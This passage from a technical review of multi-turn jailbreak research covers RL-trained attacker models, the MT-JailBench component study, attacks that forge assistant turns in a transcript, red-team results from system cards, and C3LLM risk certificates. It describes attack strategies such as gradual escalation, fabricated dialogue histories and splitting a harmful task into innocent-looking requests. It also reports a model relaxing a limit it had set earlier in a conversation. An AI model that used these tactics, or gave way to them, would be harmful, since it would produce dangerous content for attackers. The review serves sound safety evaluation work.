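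These shares are approximate. If the target's replies are random, some would have changed even with no turn deleted. Deleting one turn at a time also makes two messages both look unnecessary when either alone would have been enough.

Their training method, TRACE, uses this test to divide the reward in successful conversations. In failed ones, it puts more of the blame on messages that were unusually harmful, unusually tame or off topic for that stage. It also penalises any message that the target refuses. He and colleagues trained and tested attackers on the same three targets. Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which raised the success rate from 29.0% for the untrained attacker to 72.4%. Dividing the reward in successes raised it to 77.5%, dividing the blame in failures to 81.6%, and adding the refusal penalty to 85.0%.

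Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, use a simpler rule that requires no deletions. A judge scores every reply, and each message gets credit only for scores from its own turn onwards. Their method, decomposed credit GRPO (DC-GRPO), calculates the advantage of the message at turn t as

A_t = w_I × (r_t − mean)/spread + w_F × (R_{t+1} − mean)/spread

where r_t is the score of the immediate reply, R_{t+1} is the total of all later scores, and the means and spreads come from the same turn in the other conversations of the group. The weights w_I and w_F set the balance between immediate and future credit. One version fixes them, while the other lets them vary so that the result equals the normalised total from turn t onwards.

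Four two-message conversations show the difference. In conversation A, the target retracts its correct sum at once and then changes its mind. In B, it first concedes something harmless, then retracts the sum after the second message. C and D fail. Each cell gives the credit for the first and second messages.

| Conversation | Scores | Same credit for both messages | Immediate reply only | DC-GRPO, varying weights |
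|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | +1, +1 | +1.73, −0.58 | +1, −0.58 |
| B | 0, 1 | +1, +1 | −0.58, +1.73 | +1, +1.73 |
| C and D | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −0.58, −0.58 | −1, −0.58 |

DC-GRPO avoids two mistakes in assigning credit. If both messages get the same credit, the attacker learns to repeat A's useless second message. If each message is credited only for the immediate reply, the attacker learns to avoid B's opening, even though it made the later success possible.

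Park and colleagues tested their attackers on four targets and three benchmarks, with three tries per goal and up to five turns per try. The two versions averaged 98.3% and 97.9%. An earlier method, TROJail, averaged 86.2%, and their reproduction of another, SEMA, averaged 86.6%. The small gap between the two versions suggests that the exact weights don't matter much.

It's less clear how much of the 12-point lead comes from credit assignment. DC-GRPO's attacker was a newer and slightly larger model than the other two. But it had trained against only one of the four targets, while TROJail's figures come from attackers trained separately for each. The size of the lead also depends on how successes are counted. When Park and colleagues allowed one try and judged only the last reply, DC-GRPO and SEMA scored about the same on the target they had trained against, at 71.4% and 71.1%. DC-GRPO still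 did better on targets neither had trained against, at 57.2% to SEMA's 43.9%.

### Separating strategy from wording

Belaire and colleagues use hierarchical reinforcement learning, which here assigns credit at two levels. A high-level model is given the conversation and the goal and writes a guide, such as a persona to adopt or a topic to ask about. A low-level model, which isn't given the goal, turns the guide into a message. A separate network, the critic, estimates how much harm the conversation will eventually produce, so the high-level model can get credit for a promising opening before anything harmful has happened.

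The low-level model gets credit word by word. After the target has replied, the program blanks out one or two tokens of the attacker's message and recalculates the score without getting a new reply from the target. The change in score therefore shows how much a word affects the judge's rating of the exchange and how well the message follows its guide, which may differ from the word's effect on the target.

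Against Llama 3.1 8B, the full method succeeded within five turns on 75.2% of goals. Training only the low-level model while keeping an untrained strategist gave 47.0%, and training only the strategist gave 40.7%. A single-level attacker reached 31.2%.

These scores appear to come from tests in which the target saw only the latest message, because 75.2% matches the result in that setting. The attack scored 62.5% when the target could see the whole conversation. A target with no history can't move gradually towards a harmful state, so the hierarchy must help there in some other way, such as by trying more varied approaches. Separating strategy from wording also helped when the target had the full history. With up to 30 turns, the two-level attacker succeeded on 95% of goals and the single-level one on 35%.

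### Planning ahead or attacking at once

*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the choice between planning and greed most directly. It criticises earlier training methods as greedy. At each turn, those methods sample several messages, rank them by how harmful the immediate reply is, and train the attacker to prefer the top ones. An innocent question that makes a later harmful reply more likely therefore ranks low. TROJail instead rewards the attacker for the harmfulness of the final reply.

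Two greedily trained attackers, Siren and MTSA, averaged 47.1% and 67.3% in the tests, while ordinary GRPO with only the final reward averaged 81.4%. The gap is some evidence that planning helps, but the comparison isn't controlled because the greedy methods also used different training algorithms.

Because a single reward at the end gives little guidance, Xiong and colleagues added two rewards for intermediate turns. One equals the harmfulness of the immediate reply, or zero if the target refused. The other measures how close the reply's meaning is to the goal, and counts for more as the conversation goes on. Each message gets credit for the scores from its own turn and all later turns.

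The refusal rule is based on an experiment with extra messages inserted into existing conversations. Moderately harmful messages improved the final result, but messages harmful enough to trigger a refusal made it much worse. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a refusal in the history makes the target more defensive.

The extra rewards raised the average success rate from 81.4% to 86.2%, but the gains varied widely between models. Averaged over the three benchmarks, success rose from 65.4% to 77.8% on Gemma 2 9B and from 89.0% to 94.3% on Mistral 7B, but by less than two points on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On Gemma, the reward for immediate harm without a refusal added 10 points by itself, twice as much as the reward for staying close to the goal. So rewarding the attacker for the next reply was useful even here, provided it was also rewarded for the last one.

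The finished attacks often involve little planning. In Park and colleagues' tests, DC-GRPO's successful conversations produced their first harmful reply after an average of 1.67 turns. Against Qwen2.5 7B the average was 1.26, so at least 74% of the successes came on the first message. The reward encourages this because it adds up the scores of all five replies. An attacker gets a higher total by succeeding immediately and continuing than by preparing for one success at the end. DialTree's attacker also got a harmful reply to its first message in 26.1% of conversations, although the rate rose to 60% by the fourth turn.

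Attackers clearly become stronger when training credits each message for what happens later in the conversation. The evidence that the resulting attacks depend on long preparation is weaker, and it varies with the target and the reward.

### Plans written in advance

An attacker can also avoid much of the difficulty by never reading the target's replies. In *SEMA* (2026), the attacker writes all its messages before the conversation begins, so it does not have to learn a response to everything the target might say. Training treats the whole sequence of messages as one output with one score.

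A later message can drift from the original goal, so that the target's answer no longer tests that goal. SEMA's reward therefore combines how well the exchange matches the goal, how far the target complied and how much detail it gave. With one try per goal, SEMA succeeded 80.1% of the time on average against three targets.

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) restores the feedback by training an attacker that reads each reply and decides for itself whether to continue or stop. (This is a different group from the Feng and colleagues who study test-time training.) Most adaptive attackers need a judge during the conversation to tell them when they have succeeded. This requires extra calls, and if the same judge later marks the results, attacks it wrongly judged successful are counted as successes.

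The attacker had difficulty learning when to stop. Within one or two updates of ordinary GRPO, it either always stopped after the first message or never stopped. Once it no longer tried one of the options, no reward could teach it to use that option again. The researchers first fine-tuned the attacker on its own conversations with the correct decisions added. During reinforcement learning, they kept teaching it the correct decision directly, separately from the reward for the attack.

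Comparing SEMA with SEMA-Auto gives some idea of how much reading the replies helps. On Llama 3.1 8B, which both had trained against, SEMA's fixed plans did slightly better on one benchmark, with 79.0% against 77.5%. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, which neither had trained against, SEMA-Auto led by 76.0% to 54.8%. A fixed plan can work well on a familiar target, but it can't be adjusted when a new target responds differently.

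Much of SEMA-Auto's lead over SEMA may come from stopping before the target goes back to refusing. When only the last reply counted, SEMA-Auto averaged 82.2% over five targets on the HarmBench benchmark, and SEMA averaged 67.4%. When a harmful reply at any turn counted, the gap shrank from 15 points to 5. SEMA always sends seven messages, so the target can comply midway and refuse at the end. But SEMA's longer conversations also give it more chances to get a harmful reply when any turn counts, so it is hard to tell how much each effect narrowed the gap.

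Feng, Liu and colleagues also varied how harmful a reply had to be before the attacker learned to stop. With a low threshold, the attacker used 1.02 messages on average, and with the highest threshold it used 2.47. The final reward stayed between 0.919 and 0.937 across five runs, so at least in that set-up, the attacker could do almost as well with one message as with several.

### When a trained attacker fails

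A trained attacker uses one particular rule for choosing messages. Its true success rate can't exceed that of the best possible rule:

P(harm | trained attacker) ≤ max over all attackers of P(harm | attacker)

A high success rate therefore shows that the target is vulnerable, as long as the judge is right, but a low rate may only mean that the attacker's training went badly.

For example, Feng, Liu and colleagues trained three attackers directly against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave each attacker one try per goal. SEMA-Auto succeeded on 61.0% of goals from one benchmark and 38.4% from another, and SEMA's fixed plans succeeded on 59.8% and 26.4%. TRACE succeeded on only 4.2% and 3.8% of the same goals, and X-Teaming, the best attack that needed no training, succeeded on 5.2% and 6.3%. A tester who had only the TRACE and X-Teaming results might have called the model robust.

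The choice of practice target can matter just as much. After training against Llama 3.1 8B, Park and colleagues' attacker got a harmful last reply from GPT-oss-20B on only 1% to 4% of goals, with one try each. When they trained it against GPT-oss-20B itself, its success rate averaged 88% to 96%, depending on the version and the training schedule. The higher figures come from three tries per goal and count a harmful reply on any of the five turns in each try. But even 15 independent chances of 3.6% would give only about 42%, so the extra chances are unlikely to explain the difference.

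GRPO is especially prone to this kind of failure because it learns by comparing conversations within a group. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success per conversation, and the reward is pass or fail. In a group of ten, all the conversations will fail about 90% of the time (0.99^10), and the attacker will learn nothing from them. The attacker therefore learns less about how to break a target that looks safer at the start. TROJail's intermediate rewards and SEMA's graded scores reduce this problem by distinguishing between better and worse failures.

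Chance also affects what the attacker learns. Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the same attacker twice with ordinary GRPO, changing only the random seed. In one run it learned to stop after a single message every time, and in the other it learned never to stop. A tester who used only the attacker from the first run would have tested only single-turn conversations.

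## MT-JailBench: which parts of a multi-turn attack matter

Because the attacks described so far use different attacker models, judges and budgets, their published success rates don't show which part of an attack does the work. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, built a test framework that divides an attack into five parts and lets researchers swap them:

- The strategy is the overall plan. In the arithmetic example, the plan might be to ask about common slips before asking for a retraction.
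- Prompt generation turns the plan into messages, either all in advance or one at a time after reading each reply.
- The evaluation function is the judge, which scores replies and decides whether the attack has succeeded.
- Flow control uses the score to decide whether to continue, retry the turn, go back to an earlier one or stop.
- Refinement rewrites a message when flow control calls for a retry.

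Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from these parts and ran them on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The attacks are Crescendo, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack. Chain of Attack drafts several message sequences in advance, picks one, and backtracks when the target's replies move away from the goal.

### Equal budgets and stricter judges

Each attack first ran much as its developers had designed it, with up to 50 calls to the target. In a second test, every attack had at most ten calls and three retries per turn, and none could restart. Zhang and colleagues also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if three different judges agree. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

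| Attack | Up to 50 calls, own judge | Ten calls, own judge | Up to 50 calls, three judges | Ten calls, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door falls from second place to last. Most of Foot-in-the-Door's fall comes from the change of judge. Its own judge approved more than twice as many of its attacks as Chain of Attack's judge did, which suggests that a judge designed for one attack can overcount that attack's successes. In the strictest test, the average success rates across GPT-5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models are 49% for Crescendo, 46% for X-Teaming, 33% for Chain of Attack, 19% for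 Foot-in-the-Door and 17% for ActorBreaker.

The strict figures may be too low because they require all three judges to agree. If each judge independently missed 10% of genuine successes, this rule would miss 1 − 0.9^3 = 27% of them. The smaller budget also banned restarts as well as reducing the number of calls. The ban removes a central part of ActorBreaker's design, which relies on starting several conversations per goal.

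### Swapping the parts

To compare the parts, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced its prompt generator with those of the other attacks. They kept the best version, then did the same for refinement and finally for flow control. The generator made the most difference, and every replacement for Crescendo's was substantially worse. Better refinement and flow control gave moderate gains.

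Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, are the only two that use the target's last reply to write each message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the two attacks' generators do better, but the generators differ in other ways too.

The best combination, CrescendoX, uses Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. With equal budgets and a single judge, it beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 targets. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

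These results suggest that refinement and flow control matter more than the swaps indicated. CrescendoX averages 71% over the 21 targets and Crescendo averages 55%, a 16-point gap that comes entirely from refinement and flow control. X-Teaming, which has the same refinement and flow control as CrescendoX but a different strategy and generator, averages 51%, or 20 points less than CrescendoX. The two pairs of parts therefore matter about equally. The order of the swaps may explain why their results differ from these, because replacing one part at a time can miss parts that work well only together.

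Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs varied plans. They ran Crescendo's generator up to 15 times per goal with the same strategy and high randomness, and compared it with X-Teaming's generator, which followed a different plan each time. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more gradually and eventually reached about the same rate. X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied, but the difference shrank as the conversations continued.

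### Many turns or many tries?

The main objection to multi-turn results also concerns repeated attempts, since a long conversation may mostly give the attacker more tries. If each message has an independent 5% chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance that at least one of 20 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even if the target never sees the earlier messages.

The objection applies to the circuit breaker results of Bullwinkel and colleagues, where single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time and Crescendo 54.2%. A Crescendo run could make about 20 calls, counting rollbacks, and 20 independent tries at 3.8% would succeed at least once 1 − 0.962^20 = 54% of the time. The close match is a coincidence, since many runs would have stopped early and some goals are harder than others. Still, we can't tell from the two published figures whether the conversation itself made any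 difference.

The formula can also exaggerate the effect of retries, because an average hides differences between goals. Suppose single tries succeed 5% of the time on average. If every goal has a 5% chance, 20 tries will achieve 64% of the goals. If one goal in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, 20 tries will still achieve only 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw these differences matter when they made Llama 2's replies more random. The success rate of single tries stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the success rate over 49 tries rose because more goals had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. They recommend running a repeated-sampling baseline, in which the attacker sends the original request many times, and claiming an improvement only if the new attack beats it. Their experiments used single prompts, so they support the objection in principle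 but don't measure how much of a multi-turn attack's success comes from retries.

A fair comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks has to hold several things equal:

- the number of calls to the target, including refused messages, abandoned branches and any calls used for training
- the number of replies the judge scores
- the goals, the judge and the score that counts as a success
- the target's settings, including its system prompt, randomness and any filters
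- the attacker model and the feedback it receives

Even the same judge can favour one method. If a judge catches a share TPR of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, an attack with a true success rate α has an expected measured rate of

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two targets that each have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on the first target and misses more harmful replies on the second. The same can happen with two attacks on one target.

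He et al. nearly matched the number of calls, giving PAIR five queries to refine a single prompt and the multi-turn attacks one conversation of up to five turns. PAIR is a useful control because its attacker learns from each failure, but the target sees each prompt without the earlier ones. In *MultiBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, conversations outperformed single prompts with the same harmful intent. Both had one attempt, but a multi-turn attempt could take six messages.

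*David vs. Goliath* (2026) found that extra turns made little difference when it used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to persuade an AI agent to bypass its guardrails. During training, peak success on the hardest tasks was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-message attacker was allowed longer messages, but its prompts still ended up about 70 tokens long.

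In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.7% on single prompts to 24.7% on multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. But the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell from 63.6% to 28.9%. If the multi-turn attacks had opened with the same prompts and then continued, they could only have succeeded more often, so the two sets of tests must differ in other ways. The rises for other models therefore can't be credited to the extra turns alone.

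### What the earlier turns add

The best reply to the objection comes from experiments that score one reply to the same final message and change only the earlier turns. The editing experiments on Crescendo and STAR showed that removing or reordering those turns can sharply reduce the chance that the target complies. The number of tries can't explain this drop. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) also found that the same content could have different outcomes when sent as one prompt or over several turns, and that protection against one form didn't guarantee protection against the other.

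Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of the history an attack needs. They replayed only the last message of each successful conversation, then the last two, and so on, with the target writing new replies each time. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that reproduces the original score.

On average, about half the messages were enough. X-Teaming's two-message attacks needed an average of 73% of their messages. Since each attack needed either one message or both, the last message alone was enough in about 54% of cases. TROJail's average was 68%, which implies that the last message alone was enough in about 64% of cases. In a larger test with 111 successful five-turn attacks, X-Teaming needed an average of 51% of its messages, or between two and three of the five.

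These figures probably understate the value of the history. A single lucky replay can make the earlier messages look unnecessary, and the measure is undefined for attacks that no replay could reproduce. Wei and colleagues note that repeating each replay would make the estimate more reliable.

A message that can be left out of a replay may still have helped the attacker find the later messages. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing how TROJail's training rewards messages before the effective horizon. Giving these messages no credit for the final result improved the attacker on five of nine combinations of target and benchmark but made it worse on the other four. Giving them reduced credit improved it on all nine, raising the success rate within three attempts by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

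Earlier messages can also hinder an attack. When a five-turn attack failed, Wei and colleagues gave it five more turns in one of three ways. Averaged over six targets, X-Teaming's success rate rose by 8.8 points when it continued from where it had stopped, by 10.5 when it went back to its highest-scoring turn, and by 17.4 when it went back to that turn and kept only the messages needed to reach the same score. Some of the last gain may come from additional tries, because testing the last one, two, three and four messages of a five-message conversation takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 extra calls before the attack resumes.

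### Conversations that never took place

Human testers provided some early evidence that conversations could defeat defences built for single prompts. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) reports that Li and colleagues (2024, a different group from the one that built STAR) reached a success rate of 70.4% with multi-turn attacks written by people. Their dataset contains 537 conversations, which *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes as sorted by tactic, from disguised wording to direct requests. The success rate reflects the testers' skill and effort as well as the number of turns.

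In *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues then used simple formatting rules to turn human conversations like these into single prompts. The prompts remained effective even though the target no longer replied between messages, although people had originally found those messages through real conversations.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) also searches without holding a conversation with the target. Its program writes both sides of a dialogue that ends with the harmful request, then sends it to the target in one call as a transcript, with each turn labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The target writes only the final reply.

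The search is evolutionary, meaning that it makes new dialogues from variations on earlier ones. For each goal, it repeats these steps:

1. The program picks up to two earlier dialogues as examples. It favours those with high scores but gives the others some chance, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.
2. A generator model writes a new dialogue using one of five kinds of framing, chosen at random.
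3. The target answers the final request.
4. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 5, and the program stores the dialogue with its score.

Partial successes therefore guide the search even when the target doesn't fully comply. On 50 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded every time against GPT-oss-20B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 90% of the time against GPT-oss-120B. Crescendo reached 56% on GPT-oss-120B, but without a comparable search over whole dialogues. (The paper calls these figures "ASR@4", which here means a score of at least 4, not four tries.)

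Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then sent 40 of the most successful dialogues, unchanged, to closed models. The dialogues worked on 70% of goals with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but on 17.5% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These dialogues transferred badly to the Claude models, but a search run directly against those models might have done better.

If a target has fixed weights and no memory beyond the transcript, a forged history puts it in the same state as a real one with the same text. A multi-turn attack therefore does not need live interaction. The attacker still needs replies to learn which histories work, but it can get them from separate one-call attempts.

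The forged version requires control over the assistant's side of the transcript. A developer using a stateless interface has this control, but a person typing into a chat service that stores the history itself doesn't. A forged history may also contain replies the target would never have written. In that case, a success shows that the state is harmful, but not that an ordinary user could reach it by talking to the model.

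### Results on recent models

Wei and colleagues' continuation experiment included several models from 2026. The attack was X-Teaming, which used the older Qwen2.5-32B to write the messages, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench requests.

| Target | Five turns | Five more turns, full history | Five more turns, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
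| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna looks fairly robust after five turns, but its failure rate more than doubles with the best continuation method. A stronger attacker model might have found more failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes two kinds of multi-turn test. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user, following a persona and tactics written by policy experts. A conversation passes only if the target behaves appropriately throughout. The tests on influence operations use 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Without a system prompt or the extra safeguards used in production, the new model performed about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance,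 biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

The second test covers cyberattacks and includes the safeguards. The attacker is a language model without safety training that can make 400 calls to the target, see when its requests are blocked, and rewind to an earlier state. An automatic check determines whether the attack worked, which avoids unreliable judges. After eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

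Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, they got one by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. A judge that reads one conversation with one model can miss this kind of attack. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful ones to only two, both dual-use.

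OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. That claim is compatible with SEMA-Auto's 61% success rate against Astra, because a model can resist attacks much better than its predecessor and still fail often against an attacker trained specifically on it.

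## C3LLM: bounding the probability of harm over many conversations

Whether a search finds a harmful conversation is a poor measure of a model's risk. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a large enough space of conversations, a tester can get a catastrophic reply from any language model. Finding one therefore doesn't distinguish a model that often gives such replies from one that rarely does. Failing to find one is little evidence of safety, because the attacker may have been weak or unlucky.

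Their method, C3LLM, replaces the search with a probability. The tester specifies a distribution D over conversations, and C3LLM puts limits on

P(at least one of the replies r₁…rₙ is harmful), with the conversation drawn from D.

The result is a certificate, meaning a bound on risk that holds under listed assumptions, here with 95% confidence. The bound is distributional, meaning it applies to conversations drawn from one specified distribution.

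### Drawing conversations from a graph

C3LLM handles each harmful goal separately, in five steps:

1. Three language models write harmless-looking queries related to the goal. They follow ActorBreaker's approach of starting from connected people and books. The program keeps 100 queries.
2. The program turns each query into a vector and links two queries if their similarity is between 0.4 and 0.8. The upper limit prevents links between near-copies.
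3. A Markov process draws a sequence of five queries. Each choice depends only on the current state, which here means the current query and the set of queries already used, so no query appears twice.
4. The target answers the queries in one conversation, and a judge (GPT-4o) checks whether any reply achieves the goal.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has 50 conversations, then turns the number of harmful ones into a confidence interval.

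In the arithmetic example, the target has already answered 42 and the goal is a retraction. Here is a small invented graph.

| Query | Linked to |
|---|---|
| A. Who built the first pocket calculator? | B |
| B. Do pocket calculators ever make mistakes? | A, C |
| C. Do language models ever get sums wrong? | B, D, E |
| D. Which sums do language models get wrong most often? | C, E |
| E. Could your answer to 17 + 25 be wrong? | C, D |

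Suppose that similarity to the goal rises steadily from A to E and that each conversation has three queries.

The random node distribution does not use the links. It makes all 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences equally likely, including disjointed ones such as E, A, D.

The graph path distribution follows the links backwards, starting from the last query. In the "vanilla" version, any query can come last. In the other version, the last query must be close to the goal. If only E is close enough, the process draws C, D, E half the time, and B, C, E and D, C, E a quarter of the time each. The method excludes walks that reach a query with no unused neighbours and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

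The adaptive with rejection distribution also follows the links, but its weights depend on the target's replies. After an answer, it favours neighbours at least as close to the goal as the current query, and after a refusal, it favours those further away. In the experiments, the favoured neighbours had 2.5 times the weight of the others. Suppose the process is at C and hasn't used B, D or E. If the target answers that models get sums wrong, the chances of moving to B, D and E are 17%, 42% and 42%. If it refuses by insisting that it is right, they are 56%, 22% and 22%.

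An augmentation layer can then change individual queries at random. In the main experiments, it put a jailbreak text before each query with 20% probability, so about 67% (1 − 0.8^5) of the five-query conversations contained at least one. Wang and colleagues used the layer only with the random node distribution. A tester could instead have a second language model rewrite the queries as the conversation develops, as long as the certificate treats that model as part of the attacker.

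### The Clopper–Pearson interval

If x out of n conversations are harmful, the observed rate is x/n, but another sample would probably give a different count. The Clopper–Pearson interval covers the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For 95% confidence, its two limits satisfy

P(x or more harmful conversations, if the true rate is p_low) = 0.025

P(x or fewer harmful conversations, if the true rate is p_high) = 0.025

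With no harmful conversations, the lower limit is zero and the second equation becomes (1 − p_high)^n = 0.025. The upper limit is therefore

p_high = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 50, this is 7.1%, so a target that gives no harmful reply in 50 conversations could still fail in one of every 14. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 368 conversations without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,688.

Intervals of this kind tend to be wide, as *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes, but their actual confidence never falls below the stated level. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends other intervals for small samples, including the Wilson interval. Using the Wilson interval would make almost no difference here, because for zero out of 50 it also ends at 7.1%.

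The calculation requires independent conversations drawn from a fixed distribution. The attacker may react to replies within a conversation, but it can't use what it learned in earlier ones. Crescendo could also meet these requirements, and 50 separate runs against one goal would give a valid interval for its success rate.

### Results for six models

Wang and colleagues used 68 goals from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological dangers and 40 about cybercrime. With 50 conversations for each goal and distribution, they needed about 68,000 replies from each target. The targets came out between July 2024 and August 2025, so none is a current frontier model. The table shows the median lower and upper limits over the cybercrime goals.

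| Target | Released | Random node, with jailbreak text | Graph path, any ending | Graph path, ending near the goal | Adaptive with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | July 2024 | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
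| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | Apr 2025 | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

The paper's best-known result is a certified lower bound of over 70% for the worst model, DeepSeek-R1. The figure is 72.1%, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. It is a median over 40 goals, so about half of the goals had a lower bound below it. The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so up to 82 of the main experiment's 68 × 4 × 6 = 1,632 intervals could be expected to miss the true rate.

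On the chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large again had the highest risk, both at 55.4% to 82.1% on random queries with jailbreak text. Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.1% to 10.6% under all four distributions, the interval for one harmful conversation out of 50.

DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large were two of the three models that wrote the queries. This could affect the ranking if models are more willing to answer queries they wrote themselves, which the study didn't check. Nova Premier's figures are low in large part because its built-in guardrails often block unsafe content, so the figures don't show how the model would behave without guardrails. Amazon makes Nova Premier, employs three of the paper's six authors and supported the work with a research gift.

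Wang and colleagues conclude that ending near the goal consistently makes the graph path more effective. Across both sets of goals, the medians rose in nine of the 12 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in one. The adaptive distribution did about as well as the fixed paths that ended near the goal. It only distinguishes refusals from answers and can only choose from the same 100 queries, so it may fall short of the best adaptive attacker, which is always at least as good as the best fixed sequence.

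In a follow-up test on one goal, longer conversations generally raised the risk for Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the rise comes from having more chances to fail, which also affects the comparison with single queries. On cybercrime, DeepSeek-R1's lower limit was more than five points above its failure rate on separate queries in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution, but each conversation had five chances to fail, compared with one for each separate query. Against a fairer baseline, which sent the original five-query sequences in order, the lower limit was more than five points higher in only 22 of the 160 combinations.

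### What the certificate covers

*How catastrophic is your LLM?*, an article by the Amazon researchers with the same title as the paper, criticises existing benchmarks for giving a single score "rather than confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risks". C3LLM doesn't bound the worst case from above either. When its interval contains the true rate, we have

lower limit ≤ P(harm | D) ≤ max over all attackers of P(harm | attacker)

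The lower limit therefore also applies to the best attacker, who could always use D, but the upper limit applies only to D. Suppose exactly one of the nine billion or so sequences that C3LLM can form from 100 queries always produces a harmful reply. A random draw would almost never find it, and 50 conversations without a harmful reply would give an upper limit of 7.1%, but an attacker who knew the sequence would succeed every time.

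Changing the distribution made a large difference even when the queries stayed the same. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median goal had harmful replies in about 9% of the random conversations with jailbreak text and 32% of the adaptive ones. Attackers who write their own messages can do better. DialTree's 71% success rate against the same model came from different goals and a different judge, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but C3LLM's certificate doesn't rule out such a result. A bound that covers every attacker in some class requires another kind of proof. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives one for attackers who can make only small changes to a text.

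The certificate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge independently mislabels 2% of harmless replies as harmful, it will flag 9.6% of harmless five-reply conversations, or about five in 50. The interval for five out of 50 is 3.3% to 21.8%, so C3LLM would certify a risk of at least 3.3% for a target that never gave a harmful reply. Sampling more conversations would not fix this, because the interval would narrow around 9.6% when the true rate is zero.

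Wang and colleagues write that an interval of 40% to 60% means at least 40% of the possible sequences can produce catastrophic replies. This is true only if every sequence is equally likely. Under the graph path and adaptive distributions, a small share of the sequences could account for most of the probability.

### BEAVER: certain bounds for one prompt

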